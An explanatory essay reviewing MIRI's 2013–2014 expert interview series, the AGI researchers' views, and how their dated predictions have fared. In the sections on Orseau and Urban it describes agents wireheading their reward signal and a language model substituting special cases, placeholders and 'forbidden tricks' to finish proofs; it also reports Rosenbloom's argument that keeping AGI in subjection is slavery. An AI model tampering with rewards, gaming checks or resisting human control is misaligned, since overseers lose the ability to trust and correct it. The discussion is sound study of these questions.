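# Luke Muehlhauser's expert interviews for MIRI, 2013–2014, and what they predicted about AI

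## What the interview series was and what it asked

Between July 2013 and December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published 70 interviews with experts on its blog. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, conducted most of them. The interviews covered many subjects, including computer chips, brain emulation and space colonisation, and were not a poll on when machines would match human intelligence. The 70 do not include a few dialogues Muehlhauser held with AI researchers in 2012, or a separate set of expert interviews by Alexander Kruel that did include timeline questions.

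MIRI was founded in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 conference, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Muehlhauser ran it from 2011 to 2015. In MIRI's review of 2014, he wrote that its core goal since early 2013 had been to help create a research field for the technical problem of getting good outcomes from future AI systems with very general abilities, including self-improvement.

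Two terms come up constantly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that humans can, and Muehlhauser used it interchangeably with "human-level AI". The name was roughly a decade old at the time. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who started the AGI conferences, told Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he had needed a title for a book of papers and thought his own "Real AI" too edgy. A friend, Shane Legg, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel later found that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in passing.)

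"Friendly AI" was MIRI's term for advanced AI designed to remain beneficial to humans. In his review of 2013 for MIRI, Muehlhauser described Friendly AI research as work on the technical sub-problems of designing an AI that improves itself stably and has humane values. He told Goertzel that the term was not ideal, but that he liked obvious alternatives such as "Safe AI" even less.

### Seventy interviews

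The total includes only expert interviews and comes from MIRI's annual reviews, which list 16 for the second half of 2013 and 54 for 2014. For 2013, Muehlhauser left out two very short conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, and the transcript of a group discussion about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The "Conversations" category on MIRI's blog also includes transcripts of strategy meetings, so counting its entries will probably give a higher number.

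Judging by their titles, about half of the 2013 interviews are about AI. The first, with the economist James Miller, was about the unusual incentives facing AGI companies, and the second, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, was about AI safety engineering. The next, with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, was about the importance of the far future. Later interviews ranged more widely, covering the genetics of cognitive ability (with the physicist Stephen Hsu), the risks of new biotechnologies (Markus Schmidt), secure software (Greg Morrisett), and computer chips that cannot power all their transistors at once (Hadi Esmaeilzadeh).

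The interviews covered a wider range of subjects in 2014. In one newsletter that March, Muehlhauser (2014) announced nine new ones, including Anders Sandberg on space colonisation, John Baez on research tactics, and Randall Larsen and Lynne Kidder on the US response to biological threats. Four of the nine were about making software or AI dependable. That subject was clearly linked to MIRI's concerns, since Yudkowsky wanted designers to build AGI for safety from the start, as engineers do with autopilot software. Later guests included the neuroanatomist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Kenneth Hayworth, who headed a foundation that evaluates brain preservation methods.

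### What MIRI wanted from them

Muehlhauser gave five reasons for the strategic and explanatory work of 2013, a category that took in papers and blog posts as well as interviews. "Strategic research" was MIRI's name for work on how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. He wanted to:

- test MIRI's assumptions, and understand people who might disagree with them;
- learn things that could inform decisions about Friendly AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster);
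- make it easier for other researchers to contribute;
- build relationships with researchers who might one day do so;
- explain pieces of MIRI's own view.

He matched interviews to four of these aims, all but the third. Morrisett's was meant to test assumptions, Esmaeilzadeh's and Josef Urban's (on automated mathematical reasoning) were for learning, and Beckstead's was for explaining. "Many of the interviews" were for building relationships. Collecting forecasts is not on the list, although the second aim could have covered it. The last two aims are also a reason to be somewhat cautious about reading the series as expert opinion, because a group that is partly seeking allies and partly explaining its own views doesn't particularly need a representative sample of guests.

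Muehlhauser had no measurements of the series' success beyond web traffic and offered what he called subjective impressions. The interviews built relationships with helpful experts, but they were weak tests of MIRI's assumptions. Morrisett said he completely agreed with a MIRI post arguing that mathematical proofs improve a system's security without guaranteeing it, and he thought that redesigning a system almost always works better than adding security afterwards. Muehlhauser counted this as weak confirmation, which seems right for one sympathetic expert. The interviews also taught him new things, but changed his mind only in small ways, for example about the outlook for Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) after interviewing Esmaeilzadeh, and about the state of automated reasoning after interviewing Urban.

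### How far one interview could move a belief

Muehlhauser expected slow progress from strategic research in general, on variables such as when AI will arrive or how fast it will then improve. He thought people had already found most of the easy insights about the long-term future of AI, and that strategists had to be ready for "10 PhD theses worth of work before we get a 2:1 Bayesian update". He wasn't singling out the interviews, but the remark gives a rough idea of how much to expect from a single one.

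A Bayesian update is a change in a probability in response to evidence. Its size depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. The rule is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance, or odds of 1:1, that human-level AI will arrive by a certain year. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds to 2:1, or about 67%. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1:9, would move to 2:9, or about 18%. These are real shifts, but the first person still sees a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and the second still thinks the claim is probably false.

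If the ten theses contribute equally and independently to the update, each one multiplies the odds by the tenth root of 2, about 1.07, which takes the first person from 50% to 51.7%. An interview with a tenth of the evidence in a thesis would take them from 50% to 50.2%. Even a tenth seems generous for a few hours of staff time.

The arithmetic is crude, because some evidence is stronger than other evidence and a guest can explain in an hour what took years to find out. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, for instance, Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser about a detailed quantitative study of processor performance that he and his colleagues had already published. But an opinion about a distant date should change a listener's mind a lot only if a guest would be much more likely to express it if the date were right than if it were wrong, and it is hard to see why that would be so for a technology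 nobody has built.

Muehlhauser also had a reason for talking to people in distant fields that did not depend on likelihood ratios. He thought it was probably good to "marinate" one's brain in relevant subjects without knowing in advance which beliefs would change, because people who know more facts tend to have better intuitions. This reason fits the range of interviewees better than a plan to settle a specific question would.

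### Cheap to make, and soon a lower priority

Each interview took MIRI's staff only a few hours, compared with 5 to 25 person-hours for a short analysis post and 10 to 60 for an in-depth one. (This excludes the experts' own time, and some of them wrote article-length answers.) The interviews with Esmaeilzadeh and with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew about 13,500 unique page views each, not far behind the 15,500 for the year's most-read item, Muehlhauser's own post "When Will AI Be Created?". Muehlhauser concluded that interviews were a highly efficient way to reach some of his goals. He planned to publish at least four a month in 2014, up from an average of 2.66, and 54 came out that year, an average of 4.5 a month.

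Midway through 2014, MIRI gave interviews a lower priority "due to apparent diminishing returns", as Muehlhauser put it in MIRI's review of that year. Nearly all of the 2014 interviews had begun in 2013 or early 2014, so much of what appeared in the autumn was probably backlog. Muehlhauser published no figures to support the judgement. It doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier enthusiasm, since later interviews could be less informative than early ones even if each still took little effort.

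The decision also fitted a larger change of direction. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) does not mention interviews, but under it MIRI would finish its pending strategic research and then leave most such work to others, above all the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. MIRI itself would focus on Friendly AI research and on recruiting people to do it. Muehlhauser reported that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical agenda was and what they and their students could do about it. More conversations with experts in other fields would not have answered those questions.

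### What Muehlhauser asked

In eight complete transcripts and the first two-thirds of a ninth, Muehlhauser does not ask when AGI will arrive. Five of the eight are interviews with people who worked on AGI or close to it, the guests one would most expect to be asked: Goertzel, Paul Rosenbloom, Laurent Orseau, Bas Steunebrink and Kristinn Thórisson. The other three are with Hsu, Esmaeilzadeh and the neuroscientist Randal Koene. Muehlhauser asked these eight people 47 questions, counting follow-ups, and he asked for a date only once, in a question to Koene about the brain of a fruit fly.

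Muehlhauser mostly asked the AGI researchers about their methods. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he asked whether AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, offers "a plausible path toward real-world AGI". In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), he asked whether it is better to work backwards from the abilities an AGI would need or to keep extending the techniques that already work. He could easily have followed either question by asking when AGI might arrive, but he did not.

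In *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures* (2013), Muehlhauser said AI scientists often told him that AGI was too ill-defined to be worth discussing, and he asked which definition Rosenbloom used. Rosenbloom had a loose one for teaching but found none of the attempts to define AGI so far very satisfying. Without an agreed definition, two people who predict AGI in the same year may have different events in mind. The only future period Muehlhauser mentioned to Rosenbloom was the next 15 years, in a question about how Rosenbloom's book might influence computing.

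Muehlhauser also asked about the dangers of AI, again without asking for dates. He suggested to Rosenbloom that machines smarter than people would end up steering the future, perhaps not where people would like to go, and asked for his view of the social consequences. He asked Thórisson whether AGI designs need safety built in from the start. When Thórisson replied that fears like Stephen Hawking's rested on incorrect premises, Muehlhauser followed up twice to ask which premises he meant and whether the objection applied to MIRI's own arguments. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), much of which is about programs that can inspect and rewrite their own code, Muehlhauser asked how such a program could keep the same goals as it changes. His questions to Goertzel were more practical. MIRI wanted to start a field of Friendly AI research, so Muehlhauser asked how Goertzel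 had helped start the field of AGI.

Muehlhauser asked the guests from outside AI the questions closest to forecasting. In *Stephen Hsu on Cognitive Genomics*, he asked how feasible it would be "over the next several decades" to use a technique for selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory. He asked Esmaeilzadeh how likely a breakthrough in chip technology was. Koene works on whole brain emulation, which means building a working model of a particular brain from measurements of it and running the model on a computer. Muehlhauser asked him which research projects could show substantial progress within ten years, and then asked him to guess when scientists would emulate the fruit fly's brain. The first two-thirds of the ninth conversation, *Scott Aaronson on Philosophical Progress*, is about what philosophy is good for and how a student might make progress on its big questions.

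MIRI did work on AGI dates in the same period, but in other formats. Its 2013 output included "When Will AI Be Created?" and a paper by Fallenstein and Mennen on predicting AGI when "we know so little". Muehlhauser gave no reason in either annual review for not asking each guest for a date. He may have seen little value in collecting more guesses, which would fit his remark about the ten theses.

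Several of the other 61 interviews were with people whom it would have been natural to ask about dates, including Yampolskiy, Beckstead, Urban, Lyle Ungar and the economist Robin Hanson, whose interview was on serious futurism. Muehlhauser may well have asked one of them to name a year, but the nine transcripts would not show it.

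## The AGI researchers on how to build AGI and whether it is dangerous

Four of the five AGI researchers told Muehlhauser about methods they were working on, and none of those methods became the basis of today's leading systems. The fifth, Ben Goertzel, talked about how to start a research field. Laurent Orseau came closest to anticipating those systems, with a passing guess near the end of his interview.

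The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are large language models. Their developers train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. People write the training program, and the model acquires its knowledge and skills through training rather than from hand-written code. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of AI's part in its own research, all current frontier models use the same basic design, the Transformer.

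### Rosenbloom's search for a few general mechanisms

Paul Rosenbloom, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had spent most of three decades working on cognitive architectures, models of the fixed structure underlying a mind. Muehlhauser asked what he had learned from Soar, a project he co-led from 1983 to 1998, and how it had shaped his newer architecture, Sigma.

Soar works with if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar treats the gap as a problem to solve and stores the solution as a new rule, so that it can act at once in similar situations. Rosenbloom calls this chunking. His team produced many kinds of behaviour with a few such mechanisms, and he came to prefer this to adding a separate module for each ability. He told Muehlhauser he was looking for something like "cognitive Newton's laws". But the early versions of Soar could not handle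 perception, movement and emotion, so he built the core of Sigma from graphical models instead. These represent uncertain quantities as a network and calculate how evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others.

Rosenbloom thought this combination was a particularly promising path toward AGI, but so far it has not led there. In his memoir, *In Search of Insight* (2025), he wrote that his own history with Sigma "likely ends here", though he still saw untapped potential in it for others. Illness and retirement were part of the reason, but he had also tried for years to make chunking work in Sigma without success, so the newer system could not learn new rules from experience as the older one could.

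His preference for a few general mechanisms looks better today than the mechanism he chose. A language model can translate, program and converse using one network, with no separate module for each task. He didn't mention to Muehlhauser how much could be achieved with data and computing power. He now sees both "awe-inspiring generality" and "dangerous incompleteness" in generative AI, and expects the gaps to revive interest in cognitive architectures.

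### Is there room above the human level?

Rosenbloom was less comfortable when Muehlhauser asked about the social consequences of AGI. He said he had no particular expertise on these questions and called his answers speculations. But he had clearly thought about the questions, and he returned to most of them ten years later.

Rosenbloom's main doubt was whether there is much of what he called headroom above human intelligence. Computers already beat people at specialised tasks, but it doesn't follow that anything could be much better than people at thinking in general. Rational analysis, an approach in psychology, treats human thinking as close to the best solution for the environment people live in. If that is right, evolution may have left little room for improvement. He added that AGI could still matter a great deal, because it might provide an endless supply of systems as intelligent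 as the most intelligent person.

He put the doubt more exactly in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023). There he treats intelligence as an approximation to an ideal, such as always choosing the best action given what one knows. An intelligence explosion then requires AI systems that build better successors, each improving on the last by a percentage that does not shrink. But nothing can exceed the ideal. Suppose that people reach half of it and that each generation of AI is 10% better than the one before. After n generations the level is

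0.5 × 1.1ⁿ

which comes to 97% of the ideal at the seventh generation and would pass 100% at the eighth. If people reach only a tenth of the ideal, the growth can go on for 24 generations. (Rosenbloom gives no numbers; these are only to show how the argument works.)

A lot depends on the choice of scale and on how close people already are to the limit on the quality of decisions, and nobody knows how to measure how close they are. If each step of progress halves the remaining errors, progress never reaches the limit. A limit on quality also doesn't limit how fast an AI makes decisions or how many copies of it make them.

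In the same paper, Rosenbloom wrote that language models did not seem a promising candidate for an agent that could itself create better agents. That assessment has held up less well. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic also regularly tests how much a model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. However, Rosenbloom was assessing models that only predict the next word, and he said that additions such as reinforcement learning might significantly change the analysis. People at Anthropic also still chose which problems to work on.

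None of this settles the headroom question, because Rosenbloom never doubted that machines could be superhuman at well-defined tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is not one unified capacity, and that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If that is right, we have to ask about headroom separately for each skill.

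### Extension, marginalisation and subjection

Rosenbloom guessed that if AGI reached or passed the human level, people would have to extend themselves, through genetic changes or by merging with computers, or become marginal to the economy. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Speaking of the days when everything works well, one employee said, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". The same tool seems to extend people's work and make some of them feel marginal, though this is a small early sample and people who build AI for a living are not typical workers.

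Rosenbloom was firmest about control, telling Muehlhauser that ideas like the Laws of Robotics assume that people will keep AGI in subjection. He doubted that anyone could guarantee this for ever and thought it would be wrong even if they could. If the systems matched or exceeded people in intelligence and other attributes, he said, keeping them in subjection would amount to a new form of slavery, which would degrade both sides and possibly justify reversing the relationship. He wanted a broader ethics covering the rights and responsibilities of all kinds of agents, even at the risk that AGI would eventually supersede humanity.

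Rosenbloom still largely held this view in 2023, when he extended his objection to AI alignment, roughly the modern name for what MIRI called Friendly AI, and suggested making AI systems "responsible members of society" instead. But he defines a slave as a subordinate that is someone's property and has purposes and self-awareness. He thought that language models had no purposes, because nothing "truly matters" to them, so by his definition they are not slaves.

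MIRI wanted to give AI systems good goals from the start rather than restrain systems that had bad ones. The slavery objection seems much weaker against that approach, since parents who raise a child to be kind have not enslaved the child. Rosenbloom also doubted that any alignment done in advance could keep a sufficiently intelligent agent safe in an open world, and that worry is harder to dismiss.

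### Orseau on agents that seize their own reward

Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in Paris, worked on the mathematical theory of very general agents. In papers with Mark Ring, he had shown that some of them would "wirehead", a word that recalls experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains' reward circuits. Muehlhauser asked him to explain intuitively why some agents would do this and a knowledge-seeking agent would not.

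A reward is a signal that an agent receives from its environment. Suppose designers give a robot a point each time it cleans a room. If the robot can tamper with the signal, it can get more points by setting it permanently to the maximum than by cleaning, so a robot that simply maximises points will do that. A knowledge-seeking agent gains only when it learns something new. It can't fake this by planting information in its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it plants. Orseau wasn't quite sure, but he thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake.

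The first version of the agent worked only in deterministic environments and could mistake noise for information, so it might watch a television showing static forever. Orseau said that he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter were finishing a version without this flaw. He claimed only that the agent would not delude itself. Even the repaired version would not necessarily be safe for people, since it would have no reason to avoid an informative experiment that hurt them.

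His warning still applies to systems that do learn from scores. Anthropic's speedup test requires the faster program to pass the same correctness checks as the original, presumably because a program can run very fast if it skips required computation.

Orseau and Ring had also dropped the convenient assumption, made in most theory, that an agent's mind sits outside the world it acts on. A real AGI would be a program on a computer, and Orseau expected people to make a gigantic number of attempts to crack and modify it. He told Muehlhauser that an agent would generally find it difficult to notice that something had altered its memory.

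### AIXI and a bold guess

Hutter devised AIXI, the ideal learning agent that Muehlhauser asked about as a path to AGI. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives each program a weight of

2^(−length in bits)

so that a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all the weighted possibilities. No computer can do this exactly, since there are infinitely many programs to consider. An approximation looks for a few simple models that fit well and plans with those. Orseau told Muehlhauser that this was "a very plausible way toward real-world AGI", though he preferred to think about how an agent could learn to model its environment.

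Developers of the leading models did not start from AIXI, although their models resemble it somewhat, since they predict from their history and then learn to earn rewards. Orseau made a better prediction in an aside. While listing other fields that might lead to thinking machines, such as genetic programming, he added "let's get bold" and suggested recurrent deep neural networks, probably with some extra short-term memory.

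Deep neural networks did turn out to be the main route. A language model also has a kind of short-term memory, because each new word depends on the text so far, which Rosenbloom counts as part of the model's memory. The guess was wrong about recurrence, at least literally, since a recurrent network carries a running summary from one step to the next, whereas a Transformer looks back at the text itself. It was still the best technical guess in the five interviews, but Orseau listed it among several possibilities and gave it no probability, so it is more a sign of an open mind than a forecast.

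### Steunebrink and programs that rewrite themselves

Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, was trying to build a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. One part, the solver, does useful work. Another, the searcher, looks for improvements to the whole program, including the searcher. It may make a change only after proving that the change will be beneficial in the long run, by a measure the designers supply at the start.

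Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he had solved the problem of letting a program inspect itself whenever it needs to. His system, Sleight, divides a program's operation into tiny blocks, which gives the program about 50 million chances a second to pause and inspect itself. The proofs were harder. Orseau liked the design but thought the search for proofs would be hopelessly slow, and Steunebrink himself mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. Roughly, the theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A program that has to approve a successor may therefore be unable to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound if both reason in the same way.

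When Muehlhauser asked Steunebrink to explain a remark about danger, he replied that an agent that edits its own running code might permanently disable itself. If it instead builds a successor that is flawed yet powerful, he said, halting that successor may be technically impossible or unethical. The possibility of an AI building its successor is less remote now. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark on a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement.

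Developers test such work rather than holding it to the Gödel machine's standard of proof. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change to the code. Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

Steunebrink did not rely entirely on the Gödel machine. He doubted that anyone could start an "ultimate algorithm", sit back and wait. Developers might have to spend a lot of time with a growing system, testing it as schools test children and correcting it where necessary, which he called "the raising of the machines". This idea, which drew on another project he was working on with Kristinn Thórisson, was loose and had no date attached, but it has held up better than the Gödel machine.

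### Thórisson's case against blind search

Thórisson, who directs the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, had spent close to two decades joining hand-made parts into large systems, including software for Honda's ASIMO robot. He told Muehlhauser that he had concluded this approach could not produce an AGI quickly enough. A general system will meet tasks that its designers never anticipated, so it must be able to identify tasks, set its own subgoals and improve its own methods. He therefore thought designers should supply a small "seed" with some top-level goals and let the system build itself through experience.

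He called this constructivist AI. His prototype, AERA, learned to conduct spoken interviews by watching people in a TV-style interview. AERA's programs consist of very small pieces with predictable running times, which makes it easier for the system to monitor its own operation.

Thórisson considered all the existing approaches, including neural networks, to be hand-built, and thought only a constructivist method had a chance of achieving real generality. On extending current techniques such as deep learning, he told Muehlhauser that bottom-up work without a sense of direction, or at least a rough theory, was essentially blind search and just about the least promising way to do science. He compared people who saw steady progress toward AGI in successes like IBM's Watson to the cows in a cartoon who practise the pole vault and think they will soon be ready for the moon.

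Thórisson seems to have been wrong about what bottom-up work could build. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, writes that modern AI has progressed largely through performance-driven iteration and "alchemical" experimentation, without the theory from which reliable technology usually emerges. Anthropic describes the process similarly: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Thórisson could reply that this search isn't blind, because developers have good reason to expect bigger models to do better. He may also have been right about understanding intelligence, as opposed to building it, since Nguyen complains that the science is still missing. But he had ruled out neural networks as a route to generality, and by 2023 Rosenbloom, who was no enthusiast, called language models a very good approximation to a general agent.

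*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) lists Thórisson's AERA among the architectures that could do well as autonomous agents. Thórisson has remained sceptical of competing approaches. On Icelandic radio, he called claims that general machine intelligence is around the corner greatly exaggerated, according to IIIM's summary.

### The false premise

Thórisson told Muehlhauser that he favoured caution in applying any new knowledge, and he had written a software licence that forbids using his programs to invade privacy, violate human rights or prepare for war. But he thought fears of superhuman AI, such as Stephen Hawking's, rested on a false premise.

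Thórisson argued that existing software was brittle and unpredictable because human designers supplied all its meaning from outside and it could not examine how it achieved its goals. He thought people who feared superhuman AI were wrong to assume it would have the same faults. A system needs a model of itself to keep improving, he argued, so software with those faults could not become superhuman. A system with such a model, with goals from its programmers and workings they could inspect, would be more predictable than existing software. He expected something closer to an "autonomous hammer" than to a power-hungry dictator.

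Muehlhauser objected that Hawking and the others probably weren't assuming this. He thought they were drawing on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that a system can do great harm even if its software works perfectly, because its goal may be slightly wrong. They also argue that for almost any goal, it helps to have more resources and not to be switched off. Muehlhauser asked whether Thórisson's points undercut that reasoning as well. Thórisson answered, "Yes, absolutely," and the interview ended there.

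Muehlhauser seems to have had the stronger argument. A model of itself would help a system pursue its top-level goals, whatever they are, but would not make them the right goals. Thórisson's more promising point was that AERA runs on explicit logic, which people can inspect, and not on "largely impenetrable sub-symbolic networks". But today's leading models are such networks, so even if his reassurance was sound, it doesn't apply to them. He had granted that the fears might have some relevance to other groups' methods, which are the ones that prevailed.

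### Can a weaker system supervise a stronger one?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that bears on several of these views. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

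(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents designed all their own experiments and recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The 97% gives some support to Steunebrink's idea that people could correct a system as it grows, because it suggests that a supervisor can be less capable than the system it trains. The poor transfer does not remove Rosenbloom's doubt about a permanent guarantee, since people would need one for large models. Thórisson hoped that self-building systems would be more trustworthy, but Anthropic warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. The warning is a judgement without a measurement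 behind it, and it concerns neural networks rather than AERA.

### Goertzel's advice on starting a field

Goertzel's interview has almost nothing on how to build an AGI. He told Muehlhauser about building a community around the subject. In 2005 he started working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, and persuaded him that AGI could solve the biology of ageing. Klein struggled to raise money from investors, so the two decided to raise the profile of AGI first. They held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, largely at Klein's expense, and a full conference followed in Memphis in 2008.

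Goertzel learned from the workshop that many AI researchers already had AGI ambitions, and even projects, but kept quiet to protect their reputations. He opened the conferences to anyone with a serious approach, whatever their methods. He thought timing had mattered a great deal. He wondered whether Friendly AI had a similar group of hidden sympathisers, and warned Muehlhauser that MIRI's task would be harder if it did not.

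Much of his advice was that MIRI should be less narrow. He said it should recruit famous researchers, build links with people in neuroscience, computer security and other practical fields, and hold a conference that did not assume MIRI's own approach was the most likely to work. He thought it might do better to organise the conference with a group known for being more inclusive. He also thought MIRI defined the problem too narrowly, as making the first self-improving machines friendly and keeping them so. He preferred to describe it as raising the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI passes the human level, which would leave room for approaches that don't involve self-improving machines.

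Goertzel was right that the term "Friendly AI" was unlikely to catch on. Researchers now mostly say "AI safety" or "AI alignment". He leaned toward "Beneficial", and the BGI in the name of his later network, OpenBGI, stands for "beneficial general intelligence". His advice to involve people who build things also looks sound, because AI companies now run their own safety experiments.

Goertzel remains doubtful about the leading method. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he argues that developers give language models memory across sessions by adding software around them, not by improving the models themselves, and that scaling may never give them a proper understanding of the real world. He has a rival approach to promote, but he is not alone in his doubts. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune,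 2026), though he said this before Anthropic's results of that spring.

Goertzel and MIRI's researchers now strongly disagree about how dangerous AGI is. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the field needed a popular book, and that he was fairly sure Yudkowsky could write a great one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Goertzel rejects its core message, according to Liron Shapira, who interviewed him for the programme *Doom Debates*. Goertzel is generally optimistic about AGI, and thinks it is more likely to benefit humanity if people develop it openly than if a few companies, governments or armies control it.

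## Predictions with dates or numbers, and how they have fared

Five guests from outside AGI research gave Muehlhauser predictions specific enough to check. None of the five gave a date for AGI.

| Guest | Prediction | Falls due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josef Urban | Computers can formalise most mathematics textbooks | December 2033 | Well ahead of schedule |
| Josef Urban | Automated provers solve 80% of the lemmas in two libraries | 2033 or 2034 | 58.4% on one library by 2021 |
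| Randal Koene | First draft emulation of a fruit fly's brain | 2029–2031 at the earliest | Complete wiring map, partial models |
| Kenneth Hayworth | A project to image circuits throughout one mouse brain is feasible | 2024, given funding | No complete mouse wiring map |
| Kenneth Hayworth | No significant progress toward human brain emulation | 2024–2034 | Holding so far |
| Stephen Hsu | A genetic predictor explains 50% of the variance in cognitive ability | No date; after data on millions of people | Not assessed |
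| Hadi Esmaeilzadeh | More than half of a chip may have to stay switched off | 2023 | Right direction, share unconfirmed |
| Hadi Esmaeilzadeh | Adding cores makes processors only 3.7 to 7.9 times faster in ten years | About 2023 | Not assessed |

### Urban on reading textbooks

In *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (2013), Muehlhauser asked what trends Urban expected over the next 20 years, and whether software would replace some research mathematicians. Urban, then a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, warned that AI predictions usually come true but often take longer than expected. He then said that a breakthrough in which computers could formalise most mathematics textbooks was "quite reachable" in that time. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language so exact that a program called a proof checker can verify every step. He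 expected imperfect results at first, and his only condition was that researchers not be "really lazy".

Urban himself has done much to make this prediction come true. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) described giving a language model a 241-page topology text and a proof checker. The model wrote formal mathematics, the checker reported errors, and the model tried again. Whenever the model stopped for a minute, a script sent it the same instruction to keep working, which Urban estimates happened 1,000 to 2,000 times. Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, the model wrote about 130,000 lines for about $100 in subscription fees.

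Urban and several colleagues then repeated the exercise in Isabelle/HOL, a better-known proof system. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports complete proofs of all 806 results.

A proof checker can't verify whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence in the book. Urban found that the models sometimes wrote a special case instead of a general theorem, or left a placeholder. When he told one to finish a famous result before doing anything else, it tried "all sorts of normally forbidden tricks". People therefore still need to check the definitions and theorem statements, though these are much shorter than the proofs.

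This is only one textbook, and general topology was among the subjects that Urban thought formal libraries already covered well in 2013, so the models may have learned from similar proofs in other formal languages. But at this price, doing the same for other undergraduate textbooks looks mostly like a matter of effort. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) surveys how language models are also being used in machine-checked mathematics at the research level.

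Urban was partly wrong about how it would happen. In 2013 he thought three things had held the work back: too few texts paired with formal translations, too little formal background knowledge, and automated provers too weak to fill in the steps that authors leave out as obvious. In his 2026 experiment the language model filled in those steps. He also connected a conventional prover, but so far it had not been very useful. He was right to expect a feedback loop between learning and proof, which he had worked on since 2005. Despite his warning, the result came sooner than the 25 years he had allowed in 2014, an estimate he now calls conservative.

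### Urban's 80% prediction

Urban ended the interview with what he called a "concrete and refutable prediction" about automated theorem provers, which search for proofs without human help. At the time, they could prove 47% of the lemmas, or smaller results, in the Flyspeck library and 40% of those in the Mizar library. Flyspeck contains a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. He predicted that in 20 years they would prove 80% of the lemmas in each library, using the same hardware and the same versions of the libraries.

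Urban gave more exact terms in an email that Jason Rute posted in the online discussion *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved* (2024). The program must choose for itself which earlier results to use, and it gets 420 seconds of processor time. Urban puts the deadline at 2034 because he repeated the prediction as a bet in 2014.

The starting figure for Mizar was 40.6% of lemmas proved, from *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013). *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) reported 58.4% on the same terms, a result Urban had first announced in 2021. The best single method in the 2023 paper proved 40% of the lemmas in 30 seconds, about as many as the whole earlier collection of methods had proved in 420 seconds.

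Whether this is fast enough depends on how one extends the trend. The provers gained 17.8 percentage points in about eight years. At that rate they would gain another 27 by 2033 and reach about 85%. But the remaining lemmas are presumably harder. It may be fairer to assume that the share still unproved, which fell from 59.4% to 41.6%, keeps shrinking by the same proportion:

41.6% × (41.6 / 59.4)^(12/8) ≈ 24%

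That would leave the provers at about 76%, just short of the target.

In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024) raised the share of Mizar problems ever solved by at least one system from 75.5% to 80.7%. This doesn't win the bet, because the total includes attempts in which the program started from the results a human had used in the proof, and there is no overall time limit.

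Flyspeck is harder to judge because Urban's email gives new figures only for Mizar. In a 2021 exchange, *Technology for Which Mathematical Activities?*, he pointed to a program that had proved about 70% of the theorems in another library in 60 seconds each. Similar programs existed for HOL Light, the system in which Flyspeck is written, so progress there may be at least as good.

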